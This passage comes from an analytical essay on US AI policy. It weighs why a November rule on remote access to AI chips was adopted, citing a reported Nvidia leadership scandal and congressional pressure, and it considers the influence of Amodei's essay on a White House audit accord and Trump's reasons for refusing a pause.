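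The November chip rule probably owes more to a scandal than to a forecast about AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month after revelations of an affair with a woman whom the US government suspects of spying for China. She had worked for a company under scrutiny over suspected chip smuggling. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* notes that Huang had been the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls against China. His departure therefore also weakened resistance to such a rule.

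Congress and a dispute inside the administration added to the pressure. Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions predictions that Congress would scrutinise how chips reach China. Bessent pushed the rule through, according to a Politico report cited in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, and the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it for a department that Congress had accused of being too lax. BIS had wanted power over rented chips for some time, so these events explain the rule's timing better than they explain the idea behind it. Aschenbrenner had predicted that a spy scandal might push Washington into action, and this one did, but it led to a licensing rule for data centres, which is much less than a national project.

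Amodei's essay has the best-documented effect of any of them, though mainly on companies, since Altman publicly promised to match one of its commitments. The White House accord, which includes outside audits, came 17 days after the essay, but it also came after months of alarming incidents, any of which could have persuaded executives to accept some scrutiny. Without an account from a participant in the negotiations, nobody can say how much the essay and the incidents each contributed.

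The simplest explanation for Trump's refusal to go further is the one he gave, that strict rules could destroy trillions of dollars of value. A president who thinks AI is supporting the stock market has a reason to avoid a pause even if he knows nothing about superintelligence. He has the same reason to avoid The Project, because merging the laboratories would put much of that value under government control.
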